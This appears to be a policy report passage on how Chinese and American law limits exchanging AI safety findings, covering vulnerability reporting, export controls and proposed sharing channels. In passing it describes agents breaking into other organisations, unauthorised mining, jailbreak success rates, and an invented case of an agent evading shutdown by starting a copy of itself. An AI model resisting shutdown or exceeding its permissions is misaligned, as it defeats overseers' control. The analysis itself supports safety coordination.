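China's most direct restriction on incident findings is the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021. The industry ministry (MIIT), the internet regulator and the police ministry issued them together.

Under Article 7, a company that discovers or learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to MIIT's vulnerability platform within two days. The report names the product and version, and describes the flaw and the harm it could do. The platform passes the information to the national emergency response centre and to a notification centre under the police ministry. The company must also repair the flaw. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must notify that supplier at once.

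Article 9 bars people who find a vulnerability from publishing it before the product's provider has a remedy, unless they have assessed the need for early publication with the provider and reported to the authorities. They also may not release tools made for exploiting vulnerabilities, or give undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the provider.

The exception is useful in practice. For example, Z.ai says its models have found flaws in VMware software, and the regulations let the company report an unpatched flaw to VMware's owner. They do not let it tell Anthropic, CAISI or the Forum, even if all three use VMware software.

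The ban on sharing with foreign recipients appears in a list of conditions for people who publish vulnerabilities through websites, the media, conferences or contests. A lawyer could argue that it does not apply to a private message from someone who never meant to publish. But the ban is worded generally, and a cautious company would assume that it covers private messages too.

The Log4j affair shows how seriously MIIT takes prompt reporting. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used on servers worldwide, and told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. The exception for a product's provider allows this. But Alibaba did not promptly tell MIIT, which learned of the flaw from another source about two weeks later. MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner of its information-sharing platform for six months.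 The sanction was mild, but any Chinese engineer who considers warning a foreign company will know about it.

### Whether a flaw in a model is a vulnerability

The 2021 regulations cover "network products", including hardware and software, and do not mention AI models. An agent framework such as OpenClaw is clearly software, but a language model is a file of numbers that needs software to run, and a jailbreak exploits what the model has learned more than any error in the code.

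No Chinese court or ministry is known to have publicly settled whether the regulations cover jailbreaks. MIIT already collects flaws in AI products through its CAIVD database, and it could easily decide that the existing deadline applies to jailbreaks. However, the regulations assume that a flaw belongs to a particular version and that a patch will end it, which is seldom true of a jailbreak. Chinese university researchers also publish jailbreak methods in English fairly often, and none is known to have been penalised under the regulations.

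If jailbreaks count, a Chinese developer that finds one in its own model has two days to tell MIIT and should not tell foreign developers until the jailbreak is public. Z.ai could argue that the exception entitles it to tell Anthropic about a jailbreak that also works on Claude, because the jailbreak is then a flaw in Anthropic's product. But Z.ai would first have to know that the jailbreak works on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

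On almost any reading, the regulations do not cover a finding that a model has a dangerous ability, such as skill at designing toxins, because that ability is not a defect in a network product.

### Incident reports and the emergency guide

China has separate national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Since 1 November 2025, they have required most network operators to report a serious incident to the internet regulator's provincial office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident is serious if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan. The listed causes include attacks, vulnerabilities and software faults, so an agent that broke into a hospital's network could trigger the duty. ROME's cryptocurrency mining probably fell below the threshold, and it happened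 before the measures could easily have applied to an internal experiment.

A company that has just reported to the regulator under these duties will usually wait for an answer before it contacts a foreign rival, although the duties do not forbid it from telling anyone else.

Under interim measures of 2023, providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public must also act when they find unlawful content. They must stop the model from producing it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. A jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions would fall under this rule whether or not it counts as a software vulnerability. The measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so the rule does not apply to results from pre-release tests.

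In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published an emergency response guide for generative AI services. It describes how providers should classify incidents, grade their severity, prepare for them and respond. The guide is not law, so it neither requires nor forbids warning a foreign developer. It would help an exchange mainly by providing a published severity scale. If Chinese companies label their incidents using that scale, a foreign recipient can look up roughly what a label means. A recipient can't do that with Z.ai's risk limit, which is unpublished.

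### Data security and state secrets

The evidence behind a finding can be harder to send abroad than the finding itself. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health may count as "important data", and a company must pass a government security assessment before exporting it. The assessment normally takes up to 45 working days after the regulator accepts the application, but it can take longer. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if an authority has notified them or published a catalogue that covers it, so most test scores don't need an assessment. The logs of an agent that broke into a power company might need one, and if they contain personal information, privacy law also applies.

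A Chinese developer that wanted foreign investigators to check its account of an incident, as METR and Redwood Research did for OpenAI, would first have to review every record for important data and personal details.

Article 36 of the same law is stricter. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval, and fines can reach 5 million yuan. A Chinese platform that suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face could publish a general account, but it could not send its server records to the FBI without approval. Article 36 probably does not restrict sharing with CAISI, which is a technical body. But CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which enforces export controls, so a cautious Chinese lawyer might not distinguish between the two.

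The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, is the least predictable of these rules. Its categories of secrets include defence, science and technology, and the protection of national security. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if released. A private company's test result is not normally secret when the company produces it, but it may become secret once a ministry or a state institute such as CAICT holds it or combines it with other results to show China's weak points. The company might then be unsure whether it is still allowed to share its own result.

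These laws have not prevented some fairly sensitive publications. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published, in English, the scores of named models on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Publishing scores and general methods therefore seems to be acceptable, at least for a state-backed laboratory that knows what officials will tolerate, but publishing the questions and answers behind the scores is riskier.

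### The AI export controls of October 2026

China's export rules have begun to resemble the American ones. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is prohibited or restricted by licence. Of these, 23 are in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, and that the change targets no particular country. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the AI entries as covering leading foundation models, advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters.

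The draft would control the deployment of restricted models on servers abroad, but not access to them over the internet through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An account tied to Chinese state television gave the same explanation and said websites and mobile apps would also be exempt. For joint testing, a Chinese developer could therefore let the British institute examine an unreleased model online, but might need a licence to send the model itself to London.

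Open models are a further difficulty because anyone abroad can install them once the weights are released. A separate requirement to register some transfers in advance has applied since 16 October. Six days later, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. So Beijing does not seem to want to end open releases. If it did hold back the strongest models, CAISI and other foreign testers would lose their easiest way to learn about Chinese AI, one that needs no one's cooperation.

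The proposal's effect on safety findings depends on how much technical detail they contain. China's existing regulations define a technology export as a transfer, including of know-how, through trade, investment or "economic and technical cooperation". A safety exchange with a foreign laboratory could count as technical cooperation. A warning about an agent's behaviour would transfer no know-how worth controlling, but an explanation of the training method that caused the behaviour might. At the end of October the proposal was still a draft, and it is unknown whether a final version will exempt safety research. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) noted that the proposal appeared while the two governments were making progress on their incident channel. Officials therefore have an occasion to raise the subject.

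### Who hears first

The two systems differ most in the government's role. A Chinese company may have to inform an authority within hours or days, and it cannot tell foreigners about some flaws until they are public. An American company usually has no federal duty to tell the government first, although some state laws require reports after serious incidents. Its main legal risk comes from what it tells a listed organisation. Officials do not have to approve most messages in advance, so the company bears that risk alone.

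The two-day reporting rule also affects flaws that American companies find. Suppose Microsoft privately told Alibaba about an unpatched flaw in Alibaba's agent software. Alibaba would then have two days to report the details to MIIT, and no confidentiality agreement between the companies could override that duty. If Microsoft's products had the same flaw, the Chinese government might learn of it before Microsoft's customers had installed a fix. It would therefore be sensible for Microsoft to fix its own products before warning Alibaba, which would protect Microsoft's customers but leave Alibaba's exposed for longer.

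In the other direction, Z.ai could send Anthropic a general warning, though it might consult a regulator first, which would delay the warning. Anthropic could test the problem and find that it was worse than Z.ai thought, but it would need legal advice before explaining why to Z.ai.

The table applies the main rules to four kinds of finding. "Unsettled" means that no public ruling by a court or regulator is known.

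| Finding | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Free, even for Zhipu and BAAI | Generally free, but details of a software flaw should wait until the maker has a remedy |
| General warning without technical detail | Probably free for any recipient; an added promise to delay a model could raise antitrust problems | Probably free, but a serious incident must go to the authorities within hours |
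| Working jailbreak, sent in confidence | Usually no licence for an unlisted company; unsettled for Zhipu and BAAI, where a licence would probably be refused | Unsettled whether it is a "vulnerability"; if so, MIIT within two days, and no foreign recipient except the affected product's provider before publication |
| Test results on weapons-related capability | Scores probably free; questions, answers and methods may need a licence for any Chinese recipient | No general duty to report results from before release; scores publishable in practice; unsettled when the underlying data become important data or state secrets |

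## Arguments for and against exchange, and how it could be arranged

American and Chinese law probably lets most companies send each other general warnings, as long as they leave out technical detail. Supporters of exchange want companies or governments to start before a serious accident forces them to. Critics in Washington reply that Beijing would use the contact to catch up, while many in China suspect that Washington wants to hold China back.

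### The case for exchange

American and Chinese developers have had similar accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 among the models that have since gone beyond what their testers intended. Alibaba's researchers had described ROME's behaviour months before these incidents. A warning from either country would probably have been relevant in the other, and some warnings would have come from China.

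Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, fears that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack, but considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* instead proposes technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain.

In September, Xiao (2026) made the plan more concrete in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Government agencies would name emergency contacts, and a technical working group would meet regularly. Scientists would also be able to meet online or in third countries without risking their future travel or their employers' reputation. She describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand frontier models mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A finding sent through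 official channels therefore has to pass from experts to officials in one country, then from officials to experts in the other.

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who also wants an exchange on incidents, sets conditions for it in *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026). She says China cannot accept one country's test results as an international standard, and that safety evaluation must not be a pretext for inspecting a model's weights, training data or core engineering. These conditions would still allow a simple warning, since a developer can report that its agents resist shutdown without giving access to its model. They would matter more after a serious incident, when the recipient wanted the kind of evidence OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research.

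*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) proposes a different limit, under which the two countries would discuss how to look for dangers but not the specifics of what they find. For example, experts could compare ways to run a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices make dangerous compounds, without revealing how they got the model to help. Knight and Singer think this is in America's interest because Chinese safeguards are weak. They cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models.

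This rule would protect secrets, but it would also exclude many incident findings, because a developer has discovered them. A warning about shutdown is a borderline case because the sender can describe the behaviour without explaining how to cause it. The rule would clearly exclude a working jailbreak.

Other supporters care more about holding regular talks than about what the talks cover. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The record of existing hotlines supports their case. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel cites this in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* as a warning for any AI hotline.

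Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and incidents, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include people from industry. Routine sharing would give officials practice with minor findings, which are also the findings developers could use most often.

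Regular meetings do not guarantee that talks survive a crisis, however. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. He also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue. The seven former US officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six experts from unofficial talks and AI safety work were more hopeful on nearly every topic. Kimmel drew most of the respondents from his own contacts, so the exact ratings mean little, but people who have negotiated with Beijing seem to expect less progress.

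### Whether Beijing would act in good faith

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks serious negotiation is premature. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon could threaten both countries, but he believes the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China has also long distrusted arms control, and its leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argues that even if China signed an agreement, nobody could verify that it was complying.

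McGuire would therefore allow a narrow dialogue on safety but combine it with "maximum pressure". He estimates that much tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American models enough to want limits on both sides, and would expect Washington to catch it if it cheated.

This is a serious argument against a treaty that limits what each country may build, but a much weaker one against an exchange of warnings. A developer warned that agents may resist shutdown can test its own agents, and loses only a few days if it finds nothing. It cannot know what the sender held back, but it would know even less without an exchange. A participant acting in bad faith could still do some damage by sending a false alarm to delay a rival's release, or by asking questions mainly to learn what the rival's engineers are working on.

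The Geneva talks are also weaker evidence than they were. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* agrees that they achieved little, but argues that China has paid more attention to AI risks since then. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a position between McGuire's and the supporters'. It argues that the United States should talk to China and set up crisis channels, but refuse enforceable limits on American companies. An exchange of findings would meet that condition because no company would have to promise to stop anything.

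Pressure also makes exchange harder. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, and American companies cannot safely give detailed answers to a Chinese developer once Washington adds it to the Entity List. A longer American lead would make exchange more one-sided too, because American developers would encounter most dangers first and learn less in return. McGuire might accept that tradeoff. But many leading Chinese models are open, and criminals anywhere can use them, so Americans would still want to know what Chinese developers had found in them.

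### What a finding can give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses the risk that cooperation on safety research could help a rival build more capable models, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. It singles out tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since these tests involve information that matters to national security.

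Even a vague warning can reveal sensitive information, such as that a company has an agent capable of evading its controls. Intelligence value can be an argument for talks as well as against them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials said the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect would give Chinese officials a good reason to share less.

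*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) replies that rivals can share some safety information while giving up very little. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Boeing and Airbus do not come from countries that are military rivals. But the point holds for many findings about how agents misbehave. A description of an agent that resists shutdown helps developers more than it helps criminals, while a working jailbreak helps criminals more, at least until developers have a defence. The fear of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold some findings, but not to reject exchange altogether.

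The dispute over distillation adds resentment to this fear, since American companies that believe Chinese rivals copied their models are unlikely to want to help them. Xiao argues in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status and that American firms have used similar methods among themselves. She sees the complaint as part of a wider effort to decide who gets access to advanced AI. This does not answer the specific accusation that Chinese companies broke the terms of service on a large scale. Even if the accusation is true, though, a two-page description of an accident would not be enough to train a competitive model.

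### Chinese suspicion of American motives

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes what Chinese participants and analysts say about proposals like these. Some think the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. McGuire's plan to widen the lead before negotiating is unlikely to reassure them. Others ask why the United States wants to direct the discussion when it has no general federal law on AI, or why it does not slow its own companies first.

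Some Chinese experts also fear that joint evaluations would let American intelligence collect information about Chinese companies. They would consider any inspection of a model's weights, code or training data unacceptable. Many also doubt that American promises last. Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement and then use China's disclosures as evidence that China had not complied.

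Chinese state media have expressed both suspicion of the United States and interest in cooperating with it on AI. In June 2026, *AI for good*, published by People's Daily Online, accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately obstructing cooperation. The same month, People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

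American experts at unofficial meetings reply that a catastrophe that began in the United States would quickly reach China, according to Geopolitechs. They add that the two countries can cooperate on testing and standards without sharing core models. This is a fair answer to the fear of inspection. Doubt about American promises also matters less for warnings than for treaties, because a later president cannot take back a warning that a Chinese company has already used.

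The fear of intelligence collection is harder to answer, especially after what the former officials told Chow. A Chinese developer could protect itself by sending only what it would be willing to publish, but then it would have less reason to send it privately.

### The testing talks between Anthropic and OpenAI

Sharing is difficult even between two American companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems and published the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Early in 2026 they tried to put such testing under a binding contract, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported in September.

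The proposed terms were cautious. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which relays that report, says each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says lawyers were already involved when the companies dropped the plan for unknown reasons.

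Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, offers two possible explanations for the deal's failure. The first is that a tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could use the model's answers for distillation. The second is that the tester's warning creates a legal record. Elon Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival had documented a danger, its liability "would be enormous". Neither explanation comes from the companies, so the failed deal is weak evidence for either.

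Liability could make American companies reluctant to exchange warnings with China. If a company received a Chinese warning and released its model anyway, anyone who later sued it could use the warning as evidence, so its lawyers might prefer not to receive one. The Forum's members evidently accept this risk among themselves, but they also get regular information in return.

The two companies have continued to cooperate since the failure. Both still belong to the Forum, and in mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A similar contract with a Chinese developer would be harder to agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict users from China, so they would first have to make an exception for the Chinese testers. Science and Technology Daily (2026),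 a Chinese state newspaper, lists these restrictions among its complaints. The American companies would also gain less from the contract than the Chinese developer, because many leading Chinese models are already open.

### An invented case: an agent that evades shutdown

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing a new agent before release. The developer has signed the AIIA's commitments and is not on the Entity List. The testers give the agent a long programming task and, halfway through, order it to stop. In six of 200 trials, the agent starts a second copy of itself before the order takes effect, and the copy finishes the task. The agent never leaves the test environment and harms nobody. The developer suspects that it rewarded the agent too strongly for completing tasks.

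The developer could share three levels of detail. The *warning* is a one- or two-sentence statement that an agent evaded shutdown during a test. The *test procedure* lets others check their own agents. The *evidence* is the agent's logs and an account of how the developer trained it. The table shows what would probably happen under each arrangement, including both versions of the fourth, if the developer wanted American companies to know.

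| Arrangement | Who must approve | What detail survives | Where the finding probably stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AIIA tells the Forum | The developer; CAICT, probably after asking MIIT; the Forum's six members, if the exchange is to be regular | The warning, and perhaps the test procedure | At CAICT |
| 2. CnAISDA tells a foreign safety institute | The developer; the CnAISDA member that receives the finding, perhaps after asking officials; the foreign institute, before it tells companies | The warning and a tested procedure, without the developer's name | At the developer, before any institute hears of it |
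| 3. Governments use the incident channel | The developer; its regulator; the officials who run the channel; a US agency, before companies hear | The warning | At the Chinese regulator |
| 4a. A neutral third party passes it on | The developer; Chinese authorities, if the logs contain protected data; the third party | The warning, the test procedure and perhaps a summary of the evidence | At the developer's legal department |
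| 4b. The developer publishes a report | The developer, perhaps after asking its regulator | The warning, the test procedure and the failure rate | Nowhere, once it is public |

### Direct sharing between the AIIA and the Forum

The first arrangement would connect the organisations closest to the developers. But the developer is not required to tell the AIIA about the agent. If the developer did report it, CAICT would hear first and could warn the other Chinese members the same day. CAICT would probably ask the ministry before writing to an American industry group, and an official who saw no benefit in reporting a Chinese company's problem abroad could leave the request unanswered.

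The Forum could read an unsolicited warning from CAICT without changing any rules. A regular exchange would need new terms, and these would probably exclude everything related to distillation.

The reply would be the hardest part. Suppose Anthropic repeated the test, found the same behaviour in Claude and worked out which part of the training caused it. Because of the Entity List, it could not safely send that explanation to the whole AIIA. The Chinese developer would have given the Americans a useful finding and received little in return, and few companies would share a second finding on those terms. The Forum and the AIIA could begin with something smaller, such as a short list of agent behaviours that both sides agree to warn each other about, with one named contact on each side and no technical replies.

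### Exchange between safety institutes

Knight and Singer propose bringing experts from CnAISDA's member institutions into the official dialogue, partly to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. They also suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could keep discussions going with both countries when relations deteriorate. This route has an advantage in the shutdown case because scientists can turn a company's account into a test that others can run.

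The developer could describe the behaviour to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory could recreate the situation using open models and the British institute's Inspect software, then send the test to the institute in London. The institute could run it on American models without seeing the developer's logs or learning its name. The finding would become more reliable because it would no longer depend on one company's account. This arrangement would also satisfy Cai's conditions, since nobody would inspect the original model.

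The first step is the weak point, because CnAISDA's members are not known to hear regularly from companies. A developer might find it easier to confide in a university than in the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds rival models. The Carnegie Endowment says the government supports CnAISDA mainly in order to take part in global discussions. That gives officials some reason to let CnAISDA share useful results with a foreign partner, but CnAISDA would still need a way to obtain them.

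The British institute would then have to decide whom to tell. It could warn American developers directly or go through CAISI. If it published the test, Chinese developers could use it too.

### Reports to governments and the incident channel

Chinese companies would probably find the start of this route the most familiar. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted in the ChinAI newsletter, says that China's regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". Even without a specific legal duty, the developer might report the agent to its regulator to protect itself.

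After that, the finding would pass through people who know less and less about it. The regulator would have to persuade other ministries that the case mattered, and the officials who deal with Washington would have to agree to send it. An American official would then have to decide which companies to tell. By then, the message might be only that a Chinese agent had evaded shutdown in a test without causing damage. An engineer at OpenAI could do little with that except test for the same behavior.

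The regulator would probably keep the report to itself, because nobody was harmed and the governments have agreed on a channel for incidents, not for test results. The case might qualify under Xiao's proposal, which lists unexpected behaviour by frontier models as a subject for communication. The routine information sharing that Godek and Elmgren propose could also include it, and the industry representatives in their subgroups could explain it to officials on both sides.

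The official route would be much more useful if the agent had escaped and attacked an American hospital, since only the Chinese government could assure Washington that it had not ordered the attack.

### A neutral third party or agreed public reports

A third party could collect findings from both countries, check them, remove the companies' names and send them to every participant. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks information and incident sharing as its second most important priority. One model it considers is an information sharing and analysis centre, through which companies in an industry warn one another about threats. The agenda would include near misses in what is shared, so the shutdown case would qualify.

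A centre for both countries would need a host that both trust, perhaps Singapore or an international organisation. An article in China-US Focus proposes that the two countries share information about AI failures and accidents and give notice of risks through multilateral platforms. This would suit Beijing's preference for the United Nations, but Washington's opposition to global governance makes a small technical centre more realistic than a new UN body.

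The centre would not remove every legal problem, because under American reexport rules it would still have to withhold some American replies from listed Chinese companies.

Companies may also want to control what the centre publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Chinese companies would probably ask for the same. If every member could veto reports about its own models, the centre would release few of the findings it received. It could let members remove technical secrets from a report but not block the warning.

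A simpler arrangement would be for developers in both countries to promise to publish reports on certain kinds of incident, in a common format covering what happened, how often, how to test for it and what reduced it. In the shutdown case, the Chinese developer could publish all of this without giving criminals much help, and it could keep its logs and training details private. American developers could read the report without a contract and publish their own results in reply. Even companies on the Entity List could use those results.

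The developer might still say nothing, especially if it had no solution or was about to release the agent. A column republished by Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. A public promise would create some pressure to do better, but nobody could tell that a company had broken it unless the incident came out some other way. American companies would have to make the same promise, or Chinese developers would see it as another demand aimed at them.

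A jailbreak that also worked on American models would be too dangerous to publish immediately. A third party could hold the report in confidence, warn the affected companies and publish it after an agreed period. The third party would need permission from both governments to warn companies in both countries before publication.
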